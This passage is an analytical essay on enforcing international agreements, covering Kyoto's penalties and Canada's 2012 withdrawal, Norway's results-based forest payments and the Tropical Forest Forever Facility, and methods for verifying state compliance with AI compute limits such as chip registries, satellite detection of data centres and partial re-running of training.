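A state that cheats in a phased agreement loses only the steps that would have followed. Governments can also agree in advance on a penalty. The Kyoto Protocol set one for developed countries that emitted more than their limits between 2008 and 2012. Canada was on track to far exceed its limit but left the treaty on 15 December 2012, before anyone could rule on its emissions.

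### How the penalty worked

Each country's tradable allowance under Kyoto covered the whole five years, known as a commitment period. The rules for a country that exceeded its allowance are in UNFCCC's *Procedures and mechanisms relating to compliance under the Kyoto Protocol* (2005), a decision by the treaty's members. (The UNFCCC is the UN climate convention.) It created a compliance committee with two branches. A facilitative branch would advise countries in difficulty. An enforcement branch, made up of ten members with legal experience, would decide whether a country had emitted too much. If it had, three consequences followed:

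- The country lost 1.3 tonnes of its next allowance for every tonne of excess.
- It had three months to submit a plan for meeting its next target, and then had to report on its progress every year.
- It could not sell allowances until the branch restored its right to do so.

Before any ruling, a country had 100 days after the review of its final emissions report to buy allowances and cover the excess.

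Suppose a country has an allowance of 1,000 million tonnes and emits 1,100 million. For the excess of 100 million tonnes, it loses 130 million tonnes of its next allowance. But the country also has to agree to that next allowance. The table uses an assumed figure of 950 million tonnes for the allowance it would have accepted without a penalty.

| What the country does in the next negotiation | Next allowance (million tonnes) | What it may emit after the deduction |
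|---|---|---|
| Accepts the same allowance as it would have without a penalty | 950 | 820 |
| Holds out for 130 million tonnes more | 1,080 | 950 |
| Refuses a new limit | None | No limit |

In the second case the country faces no penalty. Even in the first, the penalty works much like a loan, because cutting an extra 1.3 tonnes five years later for each tonne over the limit is equivalent to paying interest of about 5.4% a year. If a tonne costs the same to cut in both periods, a government with a yearly discount factor of 0.95 gains or loses almost nothing by delaying. With a discount factor of 0.9, cutting 130 million tonnes five years later costs as much as cutting 77 million now, so exceeding the limit is cheaper than cutting the original 100 million now.

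### Objections to the penalty and a defence of it

In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) called a deduction a "phantom" penalty if a country can bargain it away. His main objection was that the country had to punish itself. It could also accept a new limit, miss it and carry the debt forward. At the same penalty rate, a debt of 100 million tonnes would grow to 169 million by the third period, but the rules left the rate for later periods to a future amendment. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), summarising an earlier version of his critique, notes that a country could carry the debt forward indefinitely or simply withdraw.

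Other countries could enforce the ban on selling allowances, but Barrett doubted that they always would. If a large seller were banned from selling, the price of allowances would rise and hurt the countries that needed to buy them. Also, a country that has exceeded its limit seldom has allowances to sell.

The penalties' legal force was also in doubt. Article 18 of the protocol allowed "binding consequences" only through an amendment. Three quarters of the members would have to ratify it, and it would bind only those that did. The members instead adopted the penalties by an ordinary decision and agreed to consider an amendment by the end of 2007. They had not adopted one when Barrett wrote.

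In *Report to CAN on Compliance Section of Marrakech Accords*, an account of the negotiations for environmental groups, Wiser (2001) reports that Japan, Russia and Australia had long resisted legally binding consequences and that Canada sided with those countries in the final talks. He advised against becoming too preoccupied with the issue, because no one could realistically force a country that exceeded its target to make up for it. He thought agreed procedures and political will mattered more. The facilitative branch could warn countries early, outside organisations could submit evidence, and hearings would normally be public.

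Others also favoured assistance over punishment. The IPCC report cites an argument that sanctions were undesirable because Kyoto covered only about a third of the world's emissions. Presumably the concern was that harsh penalties would discourage other countries from joining. The report also describes a middle position, in which the committee would mostly help countries and keep enforcement as a "hidden" stick.

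### Canada leaves before the count

Canada had agreed to keep its emissions 6% below their 1990 level. In 2005 they were 25% above that level, excluding forests and land use, according to figures in Barrett's paper. The Liberal government that ratified the treaty had not adopted the policies needed to comply, and in 2005 it forecast that by 2010 emissions would exceed the target by 45%. The Conservatives, who took office in 2006, said they would not implement Kyoto and aimed only to slow the growth in emissions. Emissions fell during the recession that began in 2008, but remained well above the limit.

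By December 2011, it was far too late for Canada to comply by cutting emissions or expanding forests, as the legal scholar Nigel Bankes observed in *Why Canada should not withdraw from the Kyoto Protocol* (2011). Canada could still have bought allowances from other countries, but it instead used the treaty's exit clause, which let a country leave on a year's notice after three years as a member.

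| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 December 2011 | Environment Minister Peter Kent announces the withdrawal |
| 15 December 2011 | Canada gives formal notice |
| February 2012 | The facilitative branch takes up Canada's case as an early warning |
| April 2012 | Canada replies that it sees "little value in further engagement" |
| 15 December 2012 | The withdrawal takes effect |
| 31 December 2012 | The commitment period ends |
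| 15 April 2014 | Emissions reports for 2012 are due |

The timing mattered because Canada's main obligation covered the five years as a whole. Bankes saw a strong argument that a country couldn't break this obligation until the period ended, and by then Canada would no longer be a member. If Canada had waited until January 2012 to give notice, it would still have been a member when the period ended on 31 December 2012 and would have found it harder to claim that it owed nothing.

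Even if Canada had stayed, a ruling would have taken years. The committee first had to allow the 100 days for buying allowances. The enforcement branch's ordinary procedure could then last 35 weeks if a country used all the time available for submissions and a hearing. Even if reviewing the final emissions report had taken no time, these stages would have lasted until late March 2015, more than seven years after the limit took effect.

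The facilitative branch's early warning came too late to help. Canada's government had been saying since 2006 that it wouldn't implement the treaty, but the branch took up the case more than four years into the commitment period, after Canada had given notice of withdrawal. The branch closed the matter after Canada replied.

Canada could have stayed in the protocol and escaped the deduction by refusing a second target, as Japan and Russia did, because there would then have been no allowance to reduce. Leaving also spared it an official finding that it had broken its promise. Bankes thought the government preferred being shamed for withdrawing to being shamed for failing to comply. If so, the prospect of exposure influenced Canada, but it encouraged the government to leave instead of cutting emissions.

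### Was Canada facing a C$14 billion fine?

Kent said that leaving would save Canada C$14 billion. *Canada out of Kyoto*, in Maclean's, reported this as a saving in penalties, but Kyoto imposed no fines. In his statement, Kent described the sum as a transfer from Canadian taxpayers to other countries, or C$1,600 per family. That fits an estimate of the cost of buying enough foreign allowances or credits to comply. If Canada had stayed and bought nothing, it would have faced the deduction, the plan and the ban on sales, but no financial penalty.

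Kent said that the only alternative was equivalent to taking every vehicle off Canada's roads, or to closing all its farms and cutting the heat to every building. Those comparisons show how large the gap had become by the end of 2011, but not what compliance would have cost if Canada had started earlier.

Buying surplus allowances from Russia or Ukraine would have satisfied the treaty without reducing emissions, and Kent said the payment would have no effect on the environment. Canada could instead have bought credits from projects that cut emissions in developing countries, though those projects varied in quality.

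### The missing United States and China

Kent's other reason for leaving was that Kyoto didn't limit the two largest emitters, the United States and China, which he said was why the treaty would not work (IISD, 2011). He said the treaty had once covered less than 30% of global emissions and covered less than 13% after that month's climate talks in Durban.

Canada's complaint resembles that of a town that has paid for part of a sea wall when too few others have joined in. Canada also had a particular reason to worry about the United States. If Canadian factories had to pay for their emissions and American ones did not, some production might move across the border, along with its emissions.

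But Canada knew about both gaps when it ratified the treaty in 2002. Barrett reports that after the United States refused to join, Canada and Japan insisted on generous credit for carbon absorbed by forests and land as a condition of ratifying. Canada had therefore already won easier terms because of the US absence. The treaty gave Canada no right to stop complying if large emitters stayed out, but it let any member leave without giving a reason.

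American and Chinese participation would not necessarily have brought Canada into compliance either. Canada would still have had to make deep cuts or buy allowances, and American buyers might have pushed up the price of allowances. Kent also pointed out that Canada produced only 2% of global emissions. A country with such a small share has a reason to free ride no matter how many others join.

### Why a government might sign a treaty with weak penalties

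Battaglini and Harstad (2016), in *The Political Economy of Weak Treaties*, argue that governments sometimes prefer weak penalties because these can help them win elections. In their model, a government negotiates a treaty, voters choose between a greener and a less green party, and the winner decides whether to comply or accept the sanction. Suppose complying leaves the greener party worse off by 2, the median voter by 4 and the less green party by 6, counting how much each cares about the environment.

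| Sanction | Who would comply | What the median voter wants | Which party gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Both parties | Compliance | Neither |
| 5 | The greener party only | Compliance | The greener party |
| 3 | The greener party only | To accept the sanction | The less green party |

If the sanction were 7, both parties would act the same way, so the treaty would give voters no reason to prefer either. A greener government seeking re-election would prefer a sanction of 5, and a less green one would prefer 3. Either government may therefore sign a treaty that the next government might break.

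Battaglini and Harstad mention Canada as a country that ratified Kyoto and then reneged, but the case only partly fits their model. A change of government did precede the withdrawal. But in the model the greener party complies if it wins, and the Liberals had also failed to adopt the policies needed to comply. The model also assumes that the foreign country will certainly impose the agreed sanction, whereas Kyoto's deduction was not certain to be imposed.

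### What remained after the exit

Canada's withdrawal also led to a court case over whether a legislature could prevent a government from leaving a treaty. In 2007, opposition parties passed a law requiring the government to plan how it would meet the Kyoto target. Daniel Turp, a law professor and former member of parliament, relied partly on that law when he challenged the withdrawal in Canada's Federal Court. The court rejected his case in 2012, holding that the government had the power to leave a treaty and that the law had not removed that power. By then the Conservatives had won a majority and parliament had repealed the law.

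Kyoto's enforcement branch asked its secretariat whether Canada still owed reports for the time it had been a member of the protocol. The reply, UNFCCC's *Canada's withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol* (2014), did not settle the question. Canada was still a member of the underlying climate convention and submitted emissions reports under it in 2013 and 2014, but it left out the extra information that Kyoto required.

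Leaving a treaty doesn't erase obligations that carrying it out has already created. The secretariat therefore considered whether Canada's duty to report arose together with the duties it had to report on. If so, the duty to report might have survived Canada's withdrawal. If it was separate, it probably ended on 15 December 2012.

Even if Canada's duty survived its withdrawal, it might have had little effect. The secretariat questioned whether the committee had any authority over a former member. Even if the branch could demand a plan for correcting the missing reports, it would have had no legal recourse if Canada refused. Suspending Canada from carbon trading would have changed nothing, because Canada had already lost access by leaving.

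Bankes expected wider damage to Canada's reputation. He argued that other governments would hesitate to make concessions in return for Canadian promises, including in trade talks, and might find it easier to leave treaties themselves. This damage is hard to measure. Canada signed a major trade agreement with the European Union in 2016, although by then it had a new government.

### Penalties that countries could not avoid by leaving

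A penalty deters a state only if leaving the treaty is also costly. Let K be the cost of complying, F the cost of the penalty and E the cost of leaving. If the state considers only these costs, it complies when

K ≤ min(F, E).

Suppose complying with a treaty would cost a state 10, the penalty for staying in without complying is 20, and the loss from leaving is 4. The state leaves, and doubling the penalty makes no difference. It would comply if the loss from leaving were above 10. One way to raise that loss is to require a deposit that states forfeit if they leave. For Canada, the penalty and the loss from leaving were both small compared with the cost of buying allowances.

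Kyoto's enforcement branch had more influence over countries that wanted to trade carbon. To be eligible, a country needed reliable emissions accounts and a working registry for its allowances. The branch had to suspend any country that failed these tests, and could do so in about 14 weeks under an expedited procedure. The compliance committee's report for 2008, UNFCCC (2008), includes the decisions on Greece and Canada. Greece lost its eligibility that year because of problems with its emissions accounts and regained it after correcting them. Canada set up its registry late but in time to avoid suspension. The branch later suspended several other countries, including Bulgaria, which had surplus allowances to sell.

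Suspension worked because countries valued access to the carbon market and could regain it by improving their emissions accounts, which cost far less than transforming an economy. They would also have lost access by leaving the protocol. By 2011, losing access mattered little to Canada, which had no surplus allowances to sell and did not intend to buy any. The enforcement branch could therefore press countries to fix their accounts, but it had much less power to make them cut emissions.

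The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, penalized countries for staying outside it. It banned members from trading those chemicals, and products containing them, with non-members. A country that left would have lost this trade with every remaining member, so leaving became more costly as more countries joined. Members had a reason to enforce the ban because it kept production from moving to countries without limits.

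*Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (Barrett, 2009) says that this threat was so credible that members never had to carry it out. But according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, India joined in 1992 partly because it could not make deals with members, which was shrinking its potential market. The trade ban therefore seems to have affected at least one country before it joined. India also joined because it was promised money to help it phase out the chemicals.

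The Montreal Protocol had other advantages. Substitutes for the banned chemicals were fairly cheap, and the companies that made the old chemicals were well placed to sell the new ones. By July 2007, rich countries had contributed $2.27 billion to help developing countries comply, according to Barrett's earlier paper. These advantages lowered K while the trade restrictions raised E, so Montreal's success doesn't show how well trade restrictions would work alone.

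A dispute over steel shows how trade penalties can work even against a powerful country. The United States imposed tariffs on imported steel in 2002, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled them illegal. The European Union then prepared tariffs on politically sensitive American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a closely contested state in the coming presidential election. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European tariffs were due to begin. If the United States had left the WTO, its exporters could have lost the low tariffs they enjoyed in other member countries.

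Trade restrictions would be harder to use in a climate treaty than in the Montreal Protocol, whose members mainly had to identify certain chemicals and the products that contained them. Carbon emissions depend on how a product is made, so two identical products from the same country can have very different emissions if their factories use different sources of electricity. Montreal's members dropped a plan to ban products that were made with the restricted chemicals but did not contain them, because experts concluded that it was impracticable. Governments could avoid calculating emissions for each product by restricting a non-member's trade more broadly, but Barrett warns that severe restrictions may not be credible and that countries might retaliate if they thought the treaty unfair. Governments that expect strong penalties may also demand weaker targets before they agree to join.

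## Payments made only after verified results

Canada escaped Kyoto's penalty by leaving the treaty. A state that expects to be paid for performing has less reason to leave, because it would lose the money. Under a results-based payment, the payer keeps its money until someone has measured and verified the result, so it loses nothing if its partner does nothing. The partner bears the risk instead, because it must perform first at its own expense and then trust the payer to pay.

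Governments have tried this method on a large scale with tropical forests. In 2007, UN climate talks established a framework called REDD+, short for reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation. Norway pledged up to $300 million a year for it and made agreements with forest countries including Brazil, Guyana and Indonesia.

### How the payment is calculated

The two sides first agree on a reference level, an estimate of what emissions would be without further action. They then measure actual emissions, verify the figures and apply an agreed price:

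payment = price × (reference level − measured emissions).

At $5 a tonne, a country with a reference level of 100 million tonnes and emissions of 80 million earns $100 million. If its negotiators had obtained a reference level of 110 million, it would have earned another $50 million without cutting emissions any further.

A reference level, like the business-as-usual projections at Copenhagen, may be wrong even if it is chosen in good faith. Rain can prevent forest fires, and a fall in the price of palm oil can slow clearing. The table shows how much such errors matter at $5 a tonne (emissions in millions of tonnes).

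| Reference level | Emissions without the programme | Measured emissions | Payment | Cost per tonne actually avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 80 | $100 million | $5 |
| 110 | 100 | 80 | $150 million | $7.50 |
| 100 | 85 | 80 | $100 million | $20 |
| 100 | 115 | 95 | $25 million | $1.25 |

In the third row, most of the country's payment comes from luck. In the last row, the country avoids as much as in the first but gets a quarter of the payment.

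A reference level based on past clearing leaves almost nothing to reward in countries that have cleared little forest. Negotiators can use a forecast instead, but forecasts are easy to inflate. *Questioning emissions-based approaches for the definition of REDD+ deforestation baselines* describes a baseline for Guyana, published by the consulting firm McKinsey, which assumed that the country would clear all its available forest outside protected and Amerindian areas. Critics have compared such baselines to blackmail, because a country could earn more by threatening to clear more forest.

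### Norway's agreements with Brazil, Guyana and Indonesia

Norway offered Brazil and Indonesia up to $1 billion each, according to *Responding to climate change and the global land crisis*. Norway's offer to Guyana was smaller, but large for a country with fewer than a million people.

| | Offer | What earned the money | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Up to $1 billion | Amazon deforestation below a past average | Norway suspended payments in 2019 and resumed support in 2023 |
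| Guyana | $250 million | Annual deforestation below 0.056% from 2010 to 2015 | Loss of tree cover rose after the payments ended |
| Indonesia | Up to $1 billion | Forest emissions below a past average | Indonesia ended the agreement in 2021, while still waiting for its first payment for results |

Norway's money for Brazil went into the Amazon Fund, which Brazil's national development bank manages and spends on projects in the region. By 2019 Norway had paid in more than $1 billion. That year President Jair Bolsonaro's government dissolved the committees that oversaw the fund, and Norway stopped paying. The bank kept funding existing projects but approved no new ones, although the fund still held a large balance. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva revived the fund when he took office in January 2023.

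The dispute was about who controlled the money after Norway paid it, and verifying the results could not settle that. The prospect of further payments gave Norway little influence over a government that wanted to open up the Amazon, and deforestation rose during Bolsonaro's first years in office. It later fell, but the fund's return doesn't explain when the decline began. In *Statement by the Prime Minister*, Støre (2025) congratulated Lula on a fourth consecutive year of reductions, which puts the first in 2022, before the fund reopened.

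Indonesia's main step was a moratorium that, from 2011, barred district governments from granting new licences to turn primary forest and peatland into plantations or logging sites, initially across 69 million hectares. The partnership calculated that Indonesia's emissions in 2017 were 11.2 million tonnes below the level implied by its 2006–2016 average, and Norway said it would pay $56.2 million. Indonesia ended the partnership in 2021, apparently partly because the money was slow to arrive, according to *Carbon emissions reductions from Indonesia's moratorium on forest concessions are cost-effective* (Groom, Palmer and Sileci, 2022). With a yearly discount factor of 0.9, a payment four years late is worth about two thirds as much. The two governments made a new agreement in 2022, and Norway then paid for the 2017 result.

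Indonesia had some leverage that a state lacks after destroying its missiles. The forest it had protected was still standing, so Indonesia could have let companies clear it if Norway never paid.

### What the payments achieved

Roopsind, Sohngen and Brandt (2019), in *Evidence That a National REDD+ Program Reduces Tree Cover Loss*, estimated the programme's effect by comparing Guyana with a "synthetic Guyana" built from satellite records of other countries with much forest and little deforestation, including Suriname and Gabon. Guyana lost 35% less tree cover from 2010 to 2015 than its synthetic counterpart, avoiding 12.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions. The programme also seemed to weaken the effect of high gold prices, which encourage miners to clear forest. If Norway had paid the full $250 million, each avoided tonne would have cost about $20.

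Tree cover loss rose after Norway's payments ended, which supports the finding that they had worked but also suggests that they delayed some of the loss rather than preventing it. Guyana disputed the reported rise, according to Mongabay (2019), an environmental news site. Some of the disagreement may come from different data. The researchers used data from the University of Maryland, while Guyana's forestry commission had its own system for tracking forest change, and Norway had checked the commission's figures before paying.

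Groom and colleagues examined Indonesia's moratorium by dividing the country into squares 1.2 km across. They matched squares inside the moratorium with similar ones outside, using features such as slope, distance from roads and earlier forest cover. They compared how forest cover changed in the two groups after 2011 and subtracted any difference in trend that existed before the moratorium.

By 2018 Indonesia's moratorium had saved between 117,000 and 150,000 hectares of forest on dry land, at most 0.22% of the area it covered. It had no detectable effect on peatland. Over the whole period it avoided between 67.8 and 86.9 million tonnes of emissions. At $5 a tonne, these were worth $339–434.5 million, six to eight times what Norway had agreed to pay for 2017. Yet the moratorium contributed only 3–4% of the cut Indonesia had promised to make by 2030 without foreign help.

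Norway therefore got good value, though not because the payment formula worked well. Groom and colleagues argue that the reference level came from political negotiations and had little to do with performance. They also think Norway could justifiably have withheld the part of the award for avoided peat fires and decomposition, which would have left about $24 million.

The effect may have been small partly because the national government stood to receive the money while district governments issued the licences. Groom and colleagues found little evidence of a plan to share the payments. Districts could also remove land from the moratorium by reclassifying it, and they often then licensed that land to companies.

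Protecting one forest can also push clearing into another. Groom and colleagues found no significant sign of this along the moratorium's boundaries, but their test could not show whether companies had moved to other countries. Roopsind and colleagues suggest that a region-wide programme could reduce this problem, because neighbouring countries would face similar rules.

Some evidence suggests that the condition itself matters. *A global evaluation of the effectiveness of voluntary REDD projects* (2022) cites a randomised trial in Africa in which paying households to reduce deforestation worked, and another in which unconditional payments did not. But the trials took place in different countries, so the condition may not be the only reason for the difference.

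### A fund that pays for standing forest

Garo Batmanian, the head of Brazil's forestry service, sees a perverse incentive in paying for avoided emissions. He told Semafor that a country's payments fall as it reduces deforestation (*Brazil launches forest conservation fund at COP30*, 2025). For example, if a country cuts its emissions from 100 million tonnes to 80 million and negotiators then lower its reference level to 80 million, it earns nothing for keeping emissions at that level.

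Brazil launched the Tropical Forest Forever Facility (TFFF), which Batmanian coordinates, in November 2025 to pay countries for the forest they still have. A separate investment fund would borrow $25 billion from governments and $100 billion from private investors and invest it mainly in bonds. The facility would use the profit to pay forest countries about $4 per hectare a year. More than 70 countries, with over a billion hectares between them, could qualify.

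Paying $4 per hectare on a billion hectares takes $4 billion a year, or 3.2% of the fund's $125 billion. The fund would have to earn 3.2 percentage points more than it pays its lenders, before running costs. With a margin of 2 points, it could pay only $2.50 per hectare. The fund pays investors first, and forest countries receive less if too little is left, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The design makes forest countries less dependent on yearly decisions by foreign governments but exposes them to financial markets.

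To qualify, a country must lose no more than 0.5% of its forest a year, averaged over three years, according to Carbon Brief, a climate news site. Satellites measure the loss, and the country's payment falls sharply for each hectare cleared:

- **Deforestation below 0.3%.** Each cleared hectare costs the country as much as 100 hectares of forest would earn, or $400.
- **Deforestation of 0.3–0.5%.** Each cleared hectare counts as 200, or $800.
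- **Fire damage.** Each damaged hectare counts as 35 lost hectares, or $140.

A country with 10 million hectares of forest would start from $40 million. If it cleared 0.2% of that forest, or 20,000 hectares, it would lose $8 million and receive the remaining $32 million.

These deductions may still be too small to stop people clearing land. According to Project Drawdown's *What to know about the Tropical Forest Forever Facility from COP30*, cattle or soybeans can bring in hundreds of dollars per hectare every year. Suppose a cleared hectare earns its owner $300 a year. With a discount factor of 0.9, that income is worth $3,000 today, far more than the $400 deduction, which the government bears, not the owner. If the government collects a tenth of the income in tax, clearing is worth $300 to it but costs it $400. The payment could therefore persuade a government to protect forest, but it would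 still have to regulate farmers or share the money with them.

The facility also handles reversals differently from a payment for avoided emissions. A country that clears forest after years of payments keeps the money, but it loses part of its next payment and possibly its eligibility. A 2025 draft of the rules also addressed clearing displaced to other ecosystems in the same country. If farming spread sharply into those ecosystems, the country would have to report it and could lose its benefits, according to Devex, a news site on international development.

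Brazil, Norway and five other countries adopted the facility's charter in July 2026. It gives forest countries and funders equal numbers of board seats (TFFF (2026)), so recipients have as much say in the rules as funders. Independent measurement could become disputed. At the UN climate conference in Turkey in November 2026, Indonesia asked the facility to recognise national forest monitoring systems. Carbon Brief's *Forest funding pledges fall short* (2026) notes that Indonesia had recently threatened people with prison for downloading its forest data without permission.

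### Funders waiting for each other

The facility has yet to pay any forest country. Its funders have run into the same difficulty as the governments that made conditional pledges at Copenhagen. Brazil's $1 billion depended on other countries joining, according to Context's *Can a new fund give tropical forests a future?*. Indonesia has promised to contribute $1 billion once Brazil moves ahead with its own contribution. Britain will lend £400 million if the facility passes checks, including one on its final size.

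Norway's offer of up to $3 billion is the largest and has the clearest conditions. The Norwegian government's *Q&A Tropical Forest Forever Facility (TFFF)* lists four:

1. Sponsor countries must together provide at least $10 billion by the end of 2026.
2. Norway must not provide more than 20% of the total.
3. The risk to its loan must be acceptable.
4. The Norwegian parliament must approve.

Commitments came to about $8.4 billion in mid-November 2026, after Canada offered a loan of up to C$560 million, according to Energi og Klima's *Milliarder til verdens regnskoger*. A list of pledges in JC's *COP31* (2026), a Brazilian newspaper report from a week earlier, counts Norway's $3 billion in full, but Norway may lend that much only if the total reaches $15 billion. If the total is $10 billion, Norway can provide at most $2 billion, so others must provide $8 billion. They have promised about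 $5.4 billion, which leaves a gap of about $2.6 billion, not the $1.6 billion that the $8.4 billion total suggests.

Norway judges whether its own conditions are met, so it could relax them if the facility misses the deadline. That would keep the facility going but give other funders less reason to believe Norway's next deadline. Holding to the terms would put more than a third of the promised money at risk.

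Even $10 billion would support only a smaller facility. Its backers are now presenting a first stage of $50 billion, including private money. At the same 3.2% margin, that would produce $1.6 billion a year, enough to pay $4 per hectare on 400 million hectares or $1.60 per hectare on a billion. Batmanian had expected the fund to be ready for its first investments by the conference in Turkey. Exame's *Análise* (2026) reports that when the conference met, the investment fund still had to be legally established in Luxembourg and open a bank account.

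### Paying a poorer state and paying a rival

The recipients in Norway's forest agreements could slow deforestation for much less than it was worth to the rest of the world, an advantage that rivals would lack. Groom and colleagues compare Norway's price of $5 a tonne, which they consider arguably unfair to Indonesia, with estimates of $40–200 for the damage a tonne of carbon dioxide does. There was ample room for a price that benefited both sides. Norway also had little reason to fear what Indonesia might do with the money, whereas a rival could spend a payment on the weapons or technology that the payer wants it to limit.

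In the two-state model, paying the rival 2 for every period of verified restraint would raise its payoff from 3 to 5, as much as it could get by cheating. But the payer would be left with 1, the same as if restraint had collapsed.

A smaller payment can work if the rival is almost willing to keep its promise. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a detection lag of seven periods, cheating is worth 30.9 to the rival and restraint 30. A payment of 0.2 per period, which stops once the payer detects cheating, is just enough to make restraint worth more. But if the two states are equal, the payer is also tempted to cheat, and making the payment increases that temptation. Restraint is then worth 28 to the payer, and cheating about 29.8.

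The fuel oil and reactors promised to North Korea come closer to a payment between adversaries, but North Korea was far poorer than the countries paying for them. If two equal rivals promised each other the same sum, the payments would cancel out as long as both kept the agreement. If one cheated and lost its payment, it could stop paying the other, unless a third party already held the money in escrow.

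## What can be verified about restraint in AI development

A state must detect cheating before it can respond by withholding a payment, imposing a penalty or ceasing to keep its own side of the agreement. Cheating is harder to detect with AI than with missiles. States can count missile silos in satellite images, but a data centre training a powerful AI model may look the same from above as one forecasting the weather.

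Most proposals for checking AI agreements start with chips. Developers train the most advanced models on thousands of specialised chips that run for months, and inspectors can count those chips. The trained model is much harder to track because it is a set of numbers, called weights, that anyone with access can copy.

### What an outsider would have to observe

The table lists five promises that governments might make about AI.

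| Promise | What an outsider would have to observe | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Train no model with more than a set amount of computation | All the computation that went into each model, at every site that contributed | Some of the sites may be undeclared |
| Keep automated AI research within an agreed scope | What the AI systems in a developer's data centres are working on | The same chips and models also do permitted work |
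| Test models for dangerous abilities before releasing them | The results, and proof that the tested model is the released one | A test may miss a dangerous ability |
| Report serious incidents | Incidents that nobody reported | A country that hides incidents looks like one that has none |
| Keep humans in control of military decisions | The software in weapons and command systems, and how much say operators have | Armed forces keep both secret, and software can change after an inspection |

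*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) assesses which agreements states could already verify and which they could verify after five years of serious effort. It rates rules on the computations in data centres, which would include most of the first three promises, as unverifiable in 2025 but verifiable after five years. Over the same period, the rating for a system to detect and respond to AI emergencies, the rated item closest to incident reporting, rises from "no" to "maybe". The rating for rules on AI-enabled weapons rises only from "very limited" to "limited". Counting chips would help little with weapons, because a narrow military system may need few of them.

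For rules on large-scale computation, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the job into four checks:

1. Declared data centres did the work they reported.
2. That work followed the rules.
3. The same data centres did no other large-scale work.
4. There are no large undeclared data centres.

A state that wants to cheat will look for the weakest check, so the whole system is only about as strong as that one.

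### Counting chips and tracking new ones

Governments could start by declaring where their AI chips are and who owns them. Inspectors would visit the sites and check the identifiers on a random sample of chips, while cameras and guarded exits would make it hard to remove any. Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that states could set up such a registry in less than a year.

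New chips are easier to track than old ones because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-speed memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a declared data centre.

The existing stock of chips is a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the remainder is traceable too, but that about a million chips might still be unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI has matched only 15% of the total to specific data centres, though it looked just for large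 ones.

A server could help confirm a chip's location by sending it a coded message and timing the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 km of the server. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. Scher and Thiergart expect the method to take two to four years to develop. The method relies on a secret key inside each chip, and they doubt that current chips protect their keys well enough against a determined government.

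### Finding undeclared data centres

Whether a hidden data centre matters depends on its size and on the limit that the states have agreed. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals that would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. The next table shows how long a hidden site would take to reach three such limits if each of its chips were equivalent to Nvidia's widely used H100 and performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

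| Chips | Power | What is visible from outside | Time to 10^24 | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 289 days | 8 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling units like those of a hospital or hotel | 29 days | 289 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | A cooling plant that is unusually large for the building | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
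| 100,000 | 100 MW | A much larger plant | 7 hours | 3 days | 289 days |

Satellites are useful mainly for the last two rows. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Satellites could therefore help enforce a limit of 10^27, which a site with 1,000 chips couldn't reach in a lifetime. They would do little to enforce a limit of 10^24, which the same site could reach in a month.

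These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a government were trying to, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out undeclared sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. However, their 10 MW threshold rests on a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

Electricity records can narrow the search for data centres, but only if power companies cooperate. A data centre's demand stays nearly constant day and night, which distinguishes it from an office building but not from a smelter or a cryptocurrency mine. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 labelled data centres worldwide draw more than 10 MW, and between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 MW.

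### What inspectors can learn on site

Inspectors can visit declared data centres and count the chips with existing technology, but the count doesn't show what the chips are calculating. The surest remedy is to switch the chips off, which a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require whenever other methods could not give enough assurance. Inspectors would then confirm that the chips stayed off. This would be very disruptive, because the same chips may be running hospital software or serving millions of paying customers.

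Scher and Thiergart suggest a compromise that would let data centres keep their chips running. A data centre would divide its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry text to and from users but not the large volume of updates that groups would have to exchange to train a big model together. Inspectors could check the cables and networking equipment without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the most effective options if states need verification soon.

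They acknowledge that the compromise would hamper permitted work with images and video, which requires more data, and that developers may learn to train large models over slow connections. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights using computers on different continents and ordinary internet speeds. The largest models are far bigger, but the trend weakens the method. The compromise would also probably do little to limit automated AI research, since a model that writes research code produces mostly text, and small experiments could run inside a single group.

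Measurements of power use and network traffic can suggest what kind of work a data centre is doing. Ansari cites software that identified AI training with 95% accuracy when nobody was trying to disguise the work. If a site runs 1,000 jobs, of which 20 are AI training, and the software is right 95% of the time about both kinds, it would correctly flag 19 of the 20 but wrongly flag 49 of the other 980. Nobody has systematically tested such software against a developer that disguises its work.

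### Checking a developer's account of its work

Stronger evidence comes from repeating part of what a developer claims to have done. The procedure, known as partial re-running, would work roughly as follows:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves the model's weights and records the data and code that it uses next.
2. It gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of each record. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the contents but would expose any later change to them.
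3. The inspectors choose some segments of the training at random.
4. A computer cluster that both sides trust repeats those segments, starting from the saved weights.
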